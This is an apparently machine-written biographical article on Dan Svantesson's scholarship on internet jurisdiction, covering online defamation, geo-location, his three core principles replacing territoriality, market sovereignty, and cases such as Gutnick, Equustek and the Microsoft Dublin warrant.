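# Dan Jerker B. Svantesson: career and work on internet jurisdiction and AI regulation

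## Education, doctorate and first book, 1999–2011

Dan Jerker B. Svantesson is a professor of law at Bond University, on Australia's Gold Coast, who studies which country's courts and laws may govern what people do online. Bond University's *Prof Dan Svantesson* lists him as co-director of its Centre for Space, Cyberspace and Data Law. During a research fellowship that began in 2012, he set out three core principles meant to move the subject away from territory. By then he had spent about a decade studying how rules based on location apply to the internet, where locations are hard to identify.

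### Which court, which law, and will anyone enforce it

Private international law, also called conflict of laws, is the body of rules a country uses to decide whether its courts will hear a cross-border dispute, which country's law applies, and whether to enforce a foreign judgment. Svantesson used the example of shoes bought from a German website in an interview in Bond University's *Professor Dan Svantesson takes out top research honour*. If the buyer is in Australia and the shoes are faulty, the buyer's lawyer has to work out whether an Australian court will hear the case or whether the buyer must sue in Germany. An Australian judge who takes the case may still have to decide it under German law. If the buyer wins in Australia but the seller keeps its money in Germany, the judgment is of little use unless a German court will enforce it. Despite the name, most private international law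 is national law, so two countries can resolve the same dispute differently.

Jurisdiction means a state's authority to make rules for a matter, decide disputes about it, or enforce the result. Under the territoriality principle, that authority rests mainly on where people, acts or things are located. International lawyers apply the principle both to conduct on a state's soil and to conduct elsewhere that has its main effect there. A law or order is extraterritorial when it reaches people or conduct outside the state that made it. The internet complicates claims based on effects, because a web page can have an effect in any country where somebody opens it.

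### From Sydney to the Gold Coast

Svantesson came to Australia in 1999 as a study-abroad student and stayed on for a master's degree in international law at the University of New South Wales in Sydney. He came across internet law during that degree, at a time when, as he told Bond University, there was very little written about jurisdiction online. He took his doctorate at the same university. Bond University's research pages date the award to 2004, the year he joined its law faculty. (The interview article has him starting the PhD in 2011, which cannot be right. It may be a slip for 2001.)

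Svantesson's thesis was titled *Private International Law and the Internet*, and Kluwer Law International published a 440-page book based on it under the same title in 2007. He compared Australia, England and Hong Kong, which share the common law tradition, with the United States, Germany, Sweden and China, and added a chapter on international instruments. He also added a fourth question to the three about the shoes: when should a court that can hear a case decline to do so? He identified eleven characteristics of internet communication that affect the answers and checked how far the law had already dealt with each of them, or its nearest equivalent, in older media. He followed this with a critique of the existing rules, a chapter on geo-location and two model treaties.

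Svantesson's conference paper *The not so 'borderless' internet* (2006) already contains the core of the critique. He argued that many rules of private international law are "effect-focused", meaning that they depend on where conduct has its effects and give little weight to where the person acted. A website operator therefore faces legal risk wherever the site can be reached. The rules also open a gap between jurisdiction and enforcement, because courts claim cases on wider and wider grounds while foreign courts have no matching reason to enforce the resulting judgments.

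### Where does an online defamation happen?

A defamation case shows the difficulty. Joseph Gutnick, a businessman in the Australian state of Victoria, sued the American publisher Dow Jones over an article in its magazine *Barron's*. About 1,700 of the roughly 550,000 subscribers to the online version paid with Australian-issued credit cards. In 2002 the High Court of Australia let Gutnick sue in Victoria, under Victorian law, for the harm to his reputation there.

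In *'Place Of Wrong' in the Tort of Defamation* (2005), an article in the *Bond Law Review*, Svantesson observed that the "place" of a defamation is a legal fiction, which lawmakers choose and can change. He broke a defamation into six steps and asked what would follow if the law treated each one as the place of the wrong. The table applies his steps to the Gutnick case.

| Step | Where it falls in the Gutnick case | Svantesson's assessment |
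|---|---|---|
| 1. Creation of the material | United States | No harm yet; a rule fixed here could burden the right to hold opinions |
| 2. Dispatch (uploading) | United States | Within the publisher's control, but publishers could move to friendly states; still no harm |
| 3. Taking possession (downloading) | Wherever subscribers are, including Victoria | Many places at once, mostly outside the publisher's control |
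| 4. Comprehension by a reader | Mainly the United States, partly Victoria | Harm begins here, whatever the medium; the publisher has almost no control |
| 5. Consequences, such as a lost order | Potentially anywhere | Too remote from the publisher's act; invites plaintiffs to shop for a court |
| 6. Impact on the plaintiff | Victoria, Gutnick's home | Workable only with an exception for people whose reputation lies elsewhere |

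Steps three and four usually coincide online, but they happen in different places when a reader prints an article in one state and reads it in another. Svantesson complained that the High Court's majority had blurred the two steps by referring sometimes to material that readers comprehend and sometimes to material that is only available for them to comprehend.

Svantesson settled on step four, the existing Australian position, as the least bad choice, because nobody thinks less of the plaintiff until a reader takes in the words. But he would accept it only with exceptions, because a publisher cannot know where every reader will be. The majority in Gutnick had answered this objection by saying that people who post on the Web know their material is available "to all and sundry without any geographic restriction". The American law professor Jack Goldsmith had made a similar point using the example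 of a factory whose smoke drifts into another state. The owner is still subject to that state's pollution laws, even though nobody can predict the wind.

Svantesson accepted that online publishers know their material can be read abroad, but not that they therefore intend to publish there. The editor of *Norra Skåne*, a newspaper for a small community in southern Sweden, knows that a local on holiday might open its website in Kathmandu, but that is far from intending to publish in Nepal. Svantesson therefore wanted a test that linked the act to the place, requiring that the publisher intended publication in the state or that publication there was a probable consequence of going online. He found support in Justice Michael Kirby's separate judgment, though he thought several of the precedents Kirby cited were too weak to establish the point. The test would probably not have saved Dow Jones,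 because it sold subscriptions paid for with 1,700 Australian cards.

Kirby had also suggested that courts could solve the problem through *forum non conveniens*, a doctrine that lets a court decline a case that belongs elsewhere. Svantesson doubted this because Australian courts decline a case only when they are a clearly inappropriate forum. Plaintiffs such as Gutnick, who sued in Victoria, claim only for the harm done locally, and it is difficult to name a better court for such a claim than the local one.

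### Borders on the internet

Technology might instead give publishers the control they lacked. Geo-location technology estimates where users are, so that a site can admit them, block them or treat them differently by location. In the most important version in the mid-2000s, a browser requesting a page sent its IP address, the number that identifies a connection to the network. The website's server forwarded the address to a geo-location company, which looked it up in a database and returned what Svantesson called an educated guess of the user's location. The server then showed the page, changed it or refused access. Svantesson's *Geo-identification* (2005) describes how the site of the American television network Showtime showed a user in Australia an apology and a notice that its pages were only for visitors from within the United States.

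One seller, Digital Envoy, advertised accuracy of over 99 per cent by country and about 92 per cent by city. Svantesson cautioned that such companies had a commercial interest in their claims and that critics had disputed their methods. Even at 99 per cent accuracy, a site with a million visitors would place 10,000 of them in the wrong country. He attributed some errors to the databases, which companies had to piece together from registration records, network routing data and other indirect evidence because no directory lists the locations of IP addresses. Users could also evade the system, for instance with anonymising services, and had more reason to do so to get free television than to see a local advertisement. He also saw a risk to privacy, since an estimate of a user's street reveals more than an estimate of their country and might turn an IP address into personal data under European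 law.

Judges had already made decisions that depended on this technology. In 1999 a judge in New South Wales refused to order the removal of defamatory material from a website, partly because the plaintiffs' lawyer knew of no way to block it in only one area. A year later a French court heard expert evidence that filtering by country was feasible, and ordered the American company Yahoo! to block French users from auctions of Nazi memorabilia.

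Svantesson thought geo-location had large consequences for the law. If a publisher can choose which countries to reach, he reasoned, a court in one of those countries has a fair reason to hold the publisher to local law, and the effect-focused rules start to look legitimate. When visitors from excluded countries got through anyway, he wanted courts to ask whether the operator had taken reasonable steps to keep them out. But he had traced the Web's "borderlessness" to five features, and geo-location changed only one of them, the lack of a reliable sign of users' location. The other four remained: most states do not check content at the border, distance hardly affects access, content moves easily between servers, and nobody controls the whole. Suing a foreign seller over a small purchase, such as a cheap pair of shoes, would also still cost more than the purchase.

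He was also unsure whether to welcome the change. His *Borders on, or border around* (2006) describes the same technology as a threat because it was turning an open global network into one divided like the physical world, and proposes an alternative.

### The model conventions

The alternative was to treat internet defamation separately, with its own rules and tribunal. Earlier writers, above all the American lawyers David Johnson and David Post, had wanted to let all of cyberspace regulate itself. Svantesson thought self-regulation hopeless for defamation, because people can be defamed on a website they never visit. He found a more practical precedent in domain names, which had their own governing body and dispute procedures.

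The 2006 article sets out a model convention of ten articles. The book, published a year later, has its own chapter on the proposal. The convention covers civil claims over mass communication, which excludes an email to one person. To sue a foreign publisher in a national court, a claimant needs an arguable case under both the court's own law and the law of the place where the publisher acted, normally the publisher's habitual residence or principal place of business. Once the claimant has shown an arguable case under the court's own law, the court presumes there is also one under the other law, and the publisher has to rebut that presumption. If the publisher succeeds, the court must decline to hear the case.

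The claimant can still turn to a new panel of the United Nations Human Rights Committee. The panel would apply the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects both free expression and reputation and leaves each state some room to balance them. It would find for the claimant only if a state would breach the Covenant's minimum protection of reputation by refusing the claim. This favours speech as far as the Covenant allows. Dow Jones, for example, could have tried to show that its article was lawful in the United States. If it had succeeded, Gutnick would have had to meet the panel's much stricter standard.

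Svantesson himself said the weakest part was that a court would have to assess the merits of a claim while still deciding whether it could hear it. Membership looks like a bigger problem, because only states that had ratified both the Covenant and its First Optional Protocol could join, which excluded the United States, Britain and China. The paper also calls for effective enforcement, but none of the ten articles obliges a state to enforce the panel's awards, so a claimant could win and still have no way to collect from the publisher.

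The book's second model convention dealt with cross-border contracts. Svantesson objected to courts, including Australia's, claiming jurisdiction because the parties formed the contract in their territory. When two businesses exchange offers and counter-offers by email, the place of formation is more or less accidental, and he saw no reason why it should determine which court hears the case and which law applies. For sales to consumers, he preferred the approach of a 2001 draft Hague convention, under which a seller could show that it had taken reasonable steps to avoid contracts with residents of a given state.

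Svantesson kept both models in every later edition of *Private International Law and the Internet*. The second edition, published in 2012, added trademark disputes and checklists for practitioners. He also renamed the geo-location chapter from "technology to the rescue?" to "time to take technology seriously", which suggests that he had lost patience with lawyers who ignored the technology. In the third edition, published in May 2016, he listed twelve characteristics of internet communication and expanded the coverage of trademarks to intellectual property. The fourth, published in 2021, was 803 pages long and added a fifth question, which was how far a court's order may reach once the court has jurisdiction.

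### Four phases

Svantesson's *Celebrating 20 Years of WWW* (2012) described internet regulation over the Web's first two decades as a pendulum. From 1991 to 1999, many people treated the internet as land that belonged to no one. Scholars argued over whether states should regulate it, and some courts held back. Overregulation followed from about 2000 to 2009, with Gutnick and Yahoo! as his main examples. Courts claimed jurisdiction over any conduct involving their territory or citizens, so in theory a publisher had to obey every country's laws. Enforcement lagged behind these claims, and an American court declared the French order against Yahoo! unenforceable in the United States.

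Svantesson dated a third phase, one of some under-regulation, from 2010. That year the European Union's Court of Justice held that consumers' ability to open a trader's website in their home country does not by itself show that the trader directs its business there. Svantesson thought this was irrelevant in a contract dispute, because a business that has sold to a foreign consumer has chosen to profit from that consumer's country. He thought courts should presume that the business targeted the country unless it proves otherwise. The United States also passed a statute that year requiring its courts to refuse foreign defamation judgments that they find inconsistent with American free-speech protection. He feared that other countries would retaliate in kind.

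The scheme is neater than the evidence supports. Svantesson called it subjective and conceded that the second phase might not have ended, and the third rests on two events in a single year. His boldest inference, that legal attitudes to jurisdiction have very little effect on technology, is also shaky. He based it on the number of websites, which grew about 38-fold during the harsh second phase, from some 6.5 million to almost 250 million. But one cannot tell from this count how many sites there would have been under milder rules, or how much material publishers left out for fear of a foreign court.

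In the fourth phase, Svantesson hoped for a balance between too much regulation and too little, which he had been advocating for seven years. His proposal combined geo-location with what he called "dis-targeting". A court would ask whether a publisher had taken reasonable steps to avoid a country and, if it had taken none, could provisionally assume that the publisher was targeting that country. In 2005 Svantesson had defended the local paper *Norra Skåne* on the ground that nobody in Göinge meant to publish in Kathmandu. Dis-targeting would weaken that defence. An editor who did nothing to block readers in Nepal would face a presumption that the paper was targeting them, and would have to rely on the court finding it unreasonable to expect a small local paper to pay for geo-location.

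## The research fellowship and the case against territoriality, 2012–2017

Dis-targeting was still a rule about places, because it depended on which countries a publisher had tried to avoid. In 2012 the Australian Research Council, a government research funder, awarded Svantesson a four-year Future Fellowship worth A$671,616 to study the more basic question of when a court should be able to claim jurisdiction over online conduct at all. It was Bond University's first Future Fellowship, and the university announced that he would work with Queen Mary University of London and the universities of Oslo and Stockholm. He aimed to produce a core set of principles and detailed model laws.

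The project summary on Bond University's research pages (number FT120100583) begins with the risk that anyone online, from a casual Facebook user to a large business, could be sued wherever their conduct has an impact. Svantesson planned to reassess the law in light of geo-location, Web 2.0 (sites built around what users post) and cloud computing, in which a company may keep a customer's data in another country.

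The fellowship let him do research full-time, and he told Bond University that it gave mid-level academics a chance to build an international profile. He was co-director of the law faculty's Centre for Commercial Law in these years. In 2016 he won the Vice-Chancellor's Research Excellence Award, one of Bond's top academic honours. The same year, the Dutch presidency of the Council of the European Union organised an expert meeting on jurisdiction in cyberspace, and he was the only academic to speak in its plenary session.

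### What territory stands for

In *A New Jurisprudential Framework for Jurisdiction*, a six-page essay for *AJIL Unbound*, the online companion to the *American Journal of International Law*, Svantesson (2015) set out the promised principles. He challenged the Harvard Draft, a convention on criminal jurisdiction that a group of scholars published in 1935. It never became a treaty, but international lawyers still use its list of grounds for jurisdiction, in which the drafters put territory first. A state may deal with crimes on its territory (territoriality), crimes by its own citizens (nationality), acts abroad that threaten its security (the protective principle) and a few crimes, such as piracy, wherever they happen (universality).

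Svantesson argued that the drafters had only summarised, with compromises, what courts and legislators were doing at the time, and only for criminal law. Later lawyers treated the summary as foundational. In his view, territory and nationality are "proxy principles", yes-or-no tests that stand in for how closely a state is connected to a matter and how good a reason it has to be involved. He thought the protective principle came closest to addressing these two questions of degree directly. He said that every state has a connection to, and an interest in, the crimes covered by the universality principle.

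He drew two of his core principles from the Draft in this way and added a third. Unless international law obliges a state to act, it may exercise jurisdiction only where:

1. there is a substantial connection between the matter and the state;
2. the state has a legitimate interest in the matter; and
3. exercising jurisdiction is reasonable when one weighs the state's legitimate interests against other interests.

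The third principle has the weakest basis in the Draft, as Svantesson admitted, but it probably has the largest role. He wanted it to replace both comity (the respect states show for each other's laws) and the duty not to intervene in other states' affairs. He deliberately left open whose interests count. If the interests of the parties count as well as those of states, he thought, the eleven factors he had found in private international law would all fit under his three headings. Public international law, which governs relations between states, would then share a common core with private international law.

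Svantesson did not expect the change to matter often. For a traffic offence on a state's own roads, for example, the old and new tests lead to the same result, because the state obviously has a connection to the offence and an interest in punishing it. He estimated that about 5 per cent of cases were controversial, but he gave no count to support this, so the figure is best read as a rough guess.

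### The emails in Dublin

He gave the example of a controversial case then before the American courts. In December 2013 the US government served a warrant on Microsoft for the contents of an email account. Ginsburg (2015), in *Introduction to Symposium*, noted that prosecutors wanted the emails for a drug-trafficking investigation. Microsoft kept them only on servers in Dublin and refused to hand them over.

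The territorial test depends on where the search takes place. Microsoft argued that the warrant was extraterritorial because the search would take place in Ireland, where the emails were stored. The government replied that the warrant was not extraterritorial because Microsoft's staff could retrieve the emails without leaving the United States. Svantesson found both positions plausible. The other traditional principles did not resolve the dispute either. The United States could invoke territoriality, nationality and possibly the protective principle, while Ireland could invoke territoriality, comity and its own sovereignty.

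Under the core principles, a court would ask how each country is connected to the matter, what interest each has in it, and how those interests compare. Svantesson listed these questions without answering them. The American case looks fairly strong, since the investigation was American and an American company controlled the data. Ireland's case is weak if it rests on the servers alone, because Svantesson did not think a state should have a claim over data merely because the data is stored there. It would be much stronger if the account holder lived in Ireland and relied on Irish privacy law. The court record did not include the account holder's nationality or location. Svantesson's test would have required someone to establish these facts, which is a real point in its favour.

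No court chose between the two approaches. In July 2016 a federal appeals court ruled for Microsoft, holding that Congress had not meant such warrants to reach data stored abroad. In March 2018, while the Supreme Court was considering the government's appeal, Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which requires providers to hand over data they control wherever they store it. The Supreme Court then dismissed the case as moot. Under the Act, a provider can ask a judge to weigh the two countries' interests if the customer is a foreigner living abroad and disclosure could break the law of a country that has a data agreement with the United States. The general rule therefore depends on who controls the data, and something like Svantesson's third principle applies only in a small set of exceptions.

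### Old wine, and who should pour it

*AJIL Unbound* published the essay with comments from three law professors. All three agreed that territory works badly as a basis for jurisdiction online, but they had doubts about how new the proposal was and whether it would work.

In *An Urgent Suggestion to Pour Old Wine into New Bottles*, Ryngaert (2015) traced the three criteria to Section 403 of the Third Restatement, an influential summary of American foreign relations law. Under the Restatement, a state first needs a traditional ground for jurisdiction, such as territory, and a court then asks whether using it would be reasonable. Svantesson removed the first step. Ryngaert, who teaches at Utrecht, considered this a real and welcome change because states can nearly always find some territorial link. For example, the EU's Court of Justice had allowed the EU to apply its emissions trading scheme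 to whole flights, even outside EU airspace, because the aircraft took off from or landed at an EU airport.

Section 403 also has a discouraging history. It grew out of attempts by American courts in the 1970s to restrain their own antitrust law. But by 1988 in Europe and 1993 in the United States, the top courts were taking jurisdiction in major antitrust cases on territorial grounds without much regard for comity. Ryngaert regretted that states had come to treat reasonableness as optional, and Svantesson's essay doesn't explain why they would now treat it as binding. Ryngaert wanted to keep territory as a convenient shorthand for the three criteria outside cyberspace. He also thought the state where a crime happens should normally have priority, because it has the evidence and the democratic legitimacy.

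In *Comment on "A New Jurisprudential Framework for Jurisdiction"* (2015), Tom Ginsburg of the University of Chicago compared a rule, which is simple to apply but sometimes gives the wrong answer, with a standard, which can fit each case but needs a skilled judge. In the Microsoft dispute, he worried about a false negative, in which the United States would be unable to search an account that an ordinary warrant would have opened had the server been in the country. Because companies can move data freely, he also saw a risk that some of it would end up beyond any regulator's reach. He therefore favoured the looser standard, but only if we can trust the people who apply it, since judges weighing eleven factors could otherwise substitute their own policy views for law.

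Ginsburg was fairly optimistic because he rated international judges highly and expected them to have the last word on whether a claim was lawful. But national courts decide these disputes first, as he acknowledged, and very few go any further. Only American judges ever heard the Microsoft case. A national judge who has to weigh the interests of their own government against those of a foreign one is not in a neutral position.

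The most damaging reply came from Horatia Muir Watt of Sciences Po in Paris. In *A Private (International) Law Perspective* (2015), she pointed out that her own field had already tried Svantesson's approach. American private international law also relied on territory in the 1930s. Critics then showed that territory could justify almost any outcome, and by the early 1970s the field had replaced it with substantial connections, governmental interests and the wider interests of the legal order, which are very nearly Svantesson's three principles. After decades of balancing these factors, precise criteria were still hard to find, and she called it an illusion to expect Svantesson's terms to be easier to apply. More recently, the US Supreme Court had even moved back towards territory in cases on securities fraud and human rights. She also thought the proposal too modest for a "new paradigm", since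 it still centred on states while multinational companies and private standard-setters were making their own rules.

Svantesson had anticipated the charge of vagueness. He conceded that his principles were general, but called the simplicity of territoriality an illusion. Agreeing on what follows if an act happens in Ireland helps little when nobody can agree on whether it happens there. He accepted that lawyers would develop new shortcuts over time, and did not object as long as these were built on the right foundations.

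This is a good answer for the 5 per cent of cases, but it is less convincing for the other 95 per cent, where by Svantesson's own account territory already gives the right result. Someone still has to decide which group a case belongs to, and a party with a weak case has an incentive to argue that it is one of the hard ones. In a follow-up a month later, *Reforming Jurisdiction*, Svantesson agreed that the principles were not new and said that courts should not apply them directly. Instead, lawmakers should use them to write more detailed rules for each field of law, and judges should use them to interpret those rules. That removes much of Ginsburg's worry about judges, but it leaves the hard part to whoever writes the rules. Svantesson has since used the principles in roughly this way to assess new EU rules in *European Union Claims of Jurisdiction over the Internet* (2018).

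The general idea is even older than his critics said. In *Jurisdiction Unbound*, Krisch (2022) wrote that the lawyer F.A. Mann had proposed replacing territory with close and substantial "contacts" in a famous 1964 lecture. Krisch also noted that the Fourth Restatement, published in 2018, requires a "genuine connection" between the state and what it regulates. American doctrine has therefore moved some way towards Svantesson's position, though not necessarily because of his work.

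### Control of a market

A year before the essay, Svantesson had tried a different replacement for territory. Svantesson (2014), in *Sovereignty in International Law*, opened with a dispute in Brazil over a dog that had allegedly trespassed on a neighbour's land. Somebody posted possibly defamatory remarks about it on Facebook. When a court was asked to order their removal, Facebook's Brazilian company replied that separate companies in the United States and Ireland managed the content. The judge was not persuaded and gave Facebook 48 hours to remove the posts, after which Brazilian telecoms companies would have to block the whole site. Facebook removed them.

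Svantesson thought governments had considerable power over foreign websites through the people, property and intermediaries within their borders. Lawyers often say that governments can control these websites "only" by such means, and he wanted to delete the word "only". A state that cannot reach a foreign company can still ban it from trading locally, refuse to enforce debts owed to it, or forbid residents to deal with it. He called these "market destroying measures". He argued that a state has market sovereignty, and therefore justifiable jurisdiction, over online conduct when it can effectively use such measures against the market the conduct relates to. He compared this to the seventeenth-century Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius's view that a state holds the sea along its coast because it can control ships there from the land.

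These measures are attractive because the penalty stays local. A company that finds a country's law intolerable can leave that market and carry on elsewhere. In a blog post for Oxford University Press, Svantesson suggested that states could agree to enforce their laws only through these measures. That would end threats to arrest the executives of foreign internet companies.

Svantesson described the doctrine as "insufficiently developed". He acknowledged that it would support wide claims of jurisdiction and that he had not defined a "market", though he thought antitrust law might help. He also said that states would have to avoid discriminating between companies, which raises questions under trade law.

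It also appears to favour states with large markets. Even a small state can close its market, but the strength of the threat depends on the sales a company would lose. Facebook had millions of users to lose in Brazil, but it might accept a ban from a country with fifty thousand people. Krisch describes something close to market sovereignty in his account of how states regulate global business, though that is not his article's subject. The United States requires foreign banks with American subsidiaries to show that their worldwide operations hold enough capital. The EU imposes its own rules on foreign hedge funds that want to sell there, unless their home rules are equivalent. Many states have overlapping claims of this kind, and Krisch concluded that in practice a few powerful economies set the rules while weaker states lose some of their ability to govern themselves.

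This evidence is limited, because Krisch chose fields where he expected strong pressure to regulate across borders, and he warned that they might not be representative. Mid-sized rich countries can also regulate across borders, as the Netherlands did in 2019 with a child-labour law covering every company that sells goods there. But Krisch's banking example also weakens Svantesson's main defence, that an unhappy company can leave. A shoe seller can stop selling in one country, but an international bank can hardly avoid using dollars, and a payment through an American account may expose it to American sanctions law.

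Even a state with a large market can hurt its own people by closing it. One commentator on the case pointed out that blocking Facebook would have hurt millions of Brazilian users, including the São Paulo court itself. Svantesson answered that companies cannot be above the law just because society needs them. He did not say what should stop a state from using its market to impose an unreasonable law. His later principles could limit this, because the power to close a market does not by itself show a legitimate interest in what a company does. Svantesson returned to market sovereignty when he wrote about the EU AI Act.

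The American scholar Paul Schiff Berman reached a similar view of markets through different reasoning. His *The Future of Jurisdiction* (2025) is about which American state's courts may hear a case. He asks whether a dispute involves a community enough for that community to rule on it without intruding on others. Like Svantesson, he gives little weight to the location of servers, and he thinks trying to serve a market is a better reason for jurisdiction than targeting a territory. On his view, a British manufacturer that sets out to sell across the United States should expect to be sued in New Jersey if its machine injures somebody there, even if it never targeted New Jersey.

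Berman, by contrast, looks at a community's ties to the dispute rather than its power over the company. A small community with close ties has as good a claim as a large one. He also gives some weight to the defendant's size and sophistication. In one of his examples, a Virginia prison warden sued two Connecticut newspapers in Virginia over online articles about Connecticut prisoners held there. Berman agreed with the court that Virginia had no jurisdiction, because the papers served local readers in Connecticut, but he would treat *The New York Times* differently. This reasoning would protect *Norra Skåne* without requiring it to buy geo-location software.

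The concept of community also has problems. Krisch, discussing Berman's earlier work, objected that multinational companies often belong to no community but themselves. Treating the pursuit of a market as a form of affiliation partly answers this objection. But Berman admits that people will still disagree about when a community's ties are strong enough, so Muir Watt's complaint about Svantesson's terms also applies to Berman's.

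### A worldwide order from Canada

Svantesson also asked the Supreme Court of Canada to let him intervene in *Google Inc. v. Equustek Solutions Inc., et al*, which meant making submissions without being a party to the case. Nick James, dean of Bond's law faculty, said in 2016 that Google had "sought and supported his intervention". The court's docket shows that Svantesson filed his application on 8 July 2016 and that Justice Brown dismissed it on 10 August. The judge admitted eleven of the seventeen applicants or groups, including the Wikimedia Foundation and several civil-liberties organisations, and turned away six, among them eBay.

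Equustek, a small company in British Columbia that makes industrial networking equipment, accused a distributor, Datalink, of misusing its intellectual property. When Datalink kept selling online in defiance of court orders, the Canadian courts ordered Google, which had done nothing wrong, to remove Datalink's websites from its search results. On 28 June 2017 the Supreme Court held that the order could cover Google's results in every country. *Global Effects of Google's Interlocutory Injunction*, by the law firm Goodmans, describes this as the first ruling of its kind against Google by a country's highest court. The majority reasoned that an order limited to Canada would not stop the harm, since most of Datalink's sales were elsewhere, and that Google could ask for a change if it showed that the order made it break another country's law. Two of the nine judges dissented. Michael Geist, a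 Canadian law professor, reported that they thought the order was ineffective, that Equustek had alternatives, and that the supposedly temporary injunction was in effect permanent.

The docket does not record what Svantesson wanted to tell the court, but his later work suggests that he would have urged restraint. His *Global speech regulation* (2023) examines how court orders with worldwide reach could undermine private international law as a system. The aftermath of Equustek illustrates the problem. In November 2017 a federal court in California blocked enforcement of the order in the United States, much as the same court had done for Yahoo! in 2001, and a judge in British Columbia then refused to change the order.

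### *Solving the Internet Jurisdiction Puzzle*

The main product of the fellowship, *Solving the Internet Jurisdiction Puzzle*, appeared in October 2017. In it, Svantesson (2017) argued that lawyers keep to territoriality more from habit than because any clear and generally accepted principle requires it. The second of its thirteen chapters is called "The Tyranny of Territoriality", and the third presents the three core principles as the replacement. Svantesson did not expect states to adopt these principles soon, and he proposed jurisdictional interoperability as the way forward "for now". This means making different countries' rules work together without making them identical.

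Other chapters draw finer distinctions. In the 2015 essay, Svantesson had already added the power to investigate to the usual three kinds of jurisdiction, which are the powers to make rules, decide disputes and enforce the result. This fourth kind fits the Microsoft warrant better than the other three. The book also separates whether a court has jurisdiction from how far its order may reach, which was the issue in Equustek. Under his "layered approach", different parts of the same statute can reach abroad to different extents, so a foreign company might have to respect a country's ban on abusing personal data without having to follow all its administrative rules.

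The publisher printed three endorsements, all from people working on the problem in practice. Bertrand de La Chapelle, who ran the Internet & Jurisdiction policy network, called the book "remarkably thorough and innovative" and agreed that states needed to move beyond strict territoriality to avoid a legal arms race. Cathrin Bauer-Bulst, a cybercrime official at the European Commission, called it a key contribution to the debate. Alexander Seger, who worked on the Council of Europe's cybercrime convention, hoped it would give practical reforms a solid theoretical basis. Because these are publisher's blurbs, they reveal little about the book's weaknesses, but they do show that some of the officials trying to get evidence across borders thought territoriality was an obstacle. None of the three said whether they could have used the core principles to decide who should get the emails in Dublin.

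## European posts, international reports and a first proposal for AI, 2016–2020

After his fellowship ended in 2016, Svantesson did a good deal of work for officials who needed rules they could use, like those who had endorsed *Solving the Internet Jurisdiction Puzzle*. Much of this work came through Europe, where he already had two academic posts.

### Stockholm, Brno and a new journal

Svantesson was a researcher at the Swedish Law and Informatics Research Institute, part of Stockholm University, and a visiting professor in the law faculty of Masaryk University in Brno, in the Czech Republic. Aspen Institute CE's *Dan Jerker B Svantesson* listed both posts during the fellowship, and he still held them in 2020. According to Masaryk University's *Professor Svantesson receives the MU Bronze Medal*, he has visited Brno almost every year since 2004 and worked there mainly with Radim Polčák,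 now a vice-rector. Polčák presented him with the university's Bronze Medal in November 2025 at its annual Cyberspace conference, where they also launched *Beer Law*, a book they wrote with four other scholars.

Svantesson was also the first managing editor of *International Data Privacy Law*, which Oxford University Press began publishing in 2011. He proposed his layered approach in the journal in 2013, four years before the book. Exaly's list of his papers, *Dan Jerker B Svantesson* (2024), includes two short pieces on AI and data protection that the journal published in 2017 and 2018. They are among his earliest writings on AI.

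According to Bond University, Svantesson contributed to commissioned reports for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), UN Trade and Development (UNCTAD) and the Commonwealth Secretariat. He also informally advised the OECD on revising the explanatory memorandum to its Privacy Guidelines, and was a member of the UNODC expert group for its Data Disclosure Framework.

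### The Global Status Report

His most substantial report was for the Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network, a Paris organisation that brings together governments, internet companies, technical operators, campaigners and academics. Germany, Denmark and Estonia funded the report, and the European Commission gave institutional support.

Svantesson's *Internet & Jurisdiction Global Status Report 2019* combined legal research with surveys and interviews. One hundred people answered a 17-question online survey between autumn 2018 and spring 2019. The network's secretariat had picked them for their expertise and to cover different regions and sectors. Over the same months, the project team held 63 confidential interviews, averaging more than half an hour. More than 50 people then responded to an open survey, bringing the total to the 150 contributors the network advertised. Svantesson published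 the key findings in June 2019 and the full report later that year.

In the main survey, 95 per cent expected cross-border legal problems online to become more acute within three years, and nobody disagreed. Only 15 per cent thought the right institutions existed to deal with them, and 79 per cent thought there was too little international coordination. Forty-six per cent said lawyers were not already applying the right legal concepts, while 18 per cent said they were.

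The 79 per cent is weak evidence about wider opinion, because people who take part in a network set up to improve coordination will tend to think there is too little of it. Svantesson himself warned readers not to overstate the survey's statistical relevance.

Even among these hand-picked experts, 65 per cent said they did not have easy access to enough information about the relevant laws and how they apply, and 68 per cent said the same of court decisions. Half of the academics did have easy access to the laws. Svantesson inferred that the information often exists but that other people cannot reach it, partly because they would have to pay for the databases that hold it. None of the experts mentioned academic writing as a source of information.

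### Too many laws to obey

If specialists struggle to find the law, ordinary users have very little chance of finding it. Svantesson had already developed two terms for this problem. A contextual legal system is all the norms, from any country or from international law, that apply to a person's particular activity. It changes with the activity, and its norms may contradict each other because nobody designed them to fit together. Hyper-regulation occurs when this system is too complex to comply with, but there is still a real risk that at least some of it will be enforced.

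In *(Private) International Law for a Digitalised World* (2020), Svantesson examined which laws might apply to a single unflattering social media post about another person. The author may have to consider the law of the country she is in, the countries where she lives and holds citizenship, and the United States, where most of the big platforms are based. She may also have to consider the laws of countries connected to the person she describes, including any where that person has a reputation to protect. Many legal systems also look to where somebody downloads or reads the post, so she would need to know where each of her friends will be when they read it, and where others will be when they read a reposted copy. The country where the platform stores the post might matter too.

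Svantesson thought the internet keeps working mainly because states struggle to enforce their laws abroad, and less because they choose to hold back. This points to a weakness in his definition. Almost everyone who posts online meets the first condition, and the second requires only that enforcement be "more than a theoretical possibility". He accepted that the great majority of posts lead to no legal trouble. The term therefore covers a journalist who might be arrested while changing planes, and perhaps also someone complaining about a foreign hotel, who faces almost no risk.

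### Three tests of EU law

In a 2018 article for the online journal *JIPITEC*, Svantesson used his three core principles to ask whether the EU was adding to hyper-regulation. He wrote it during two weeks as a visitor at the EU's Court of Justice, when he was about to criticise one of the court's judgments.

| EU development | Substantial connection | Legitimate interest | Balance with other interests |
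|---|---|---|---|
| Article 3 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers foreign businesses that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there | Highly questionable | Probably met | Not met |
| The 2018 e-evidence proposals, which would let authorities demand data from foreign service providers | Not met | Met on the whole | Handled well |
| The *Bolagsupplysningen* judgment of 2017, if it allows worldwide removal orders | Not met | Not met | Not met |
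| The same judgment, if it allows only EU-wide orders | No clear verdict | No clear verdict | Doubtful |

Svantesson mainly criticised the GDPR's drafters for not using his layered approach. Article 3 sets one threshold for almost the whole law, from needing a lawful ground to use personal data to having to appoint a data protection officer. He called this "a major blunder". He expected many small foreign firms to ignore the law, regulators to pursue only an arbitrary few of them, and other firms to block Europeans, as the *Chicago Tribune* had done.

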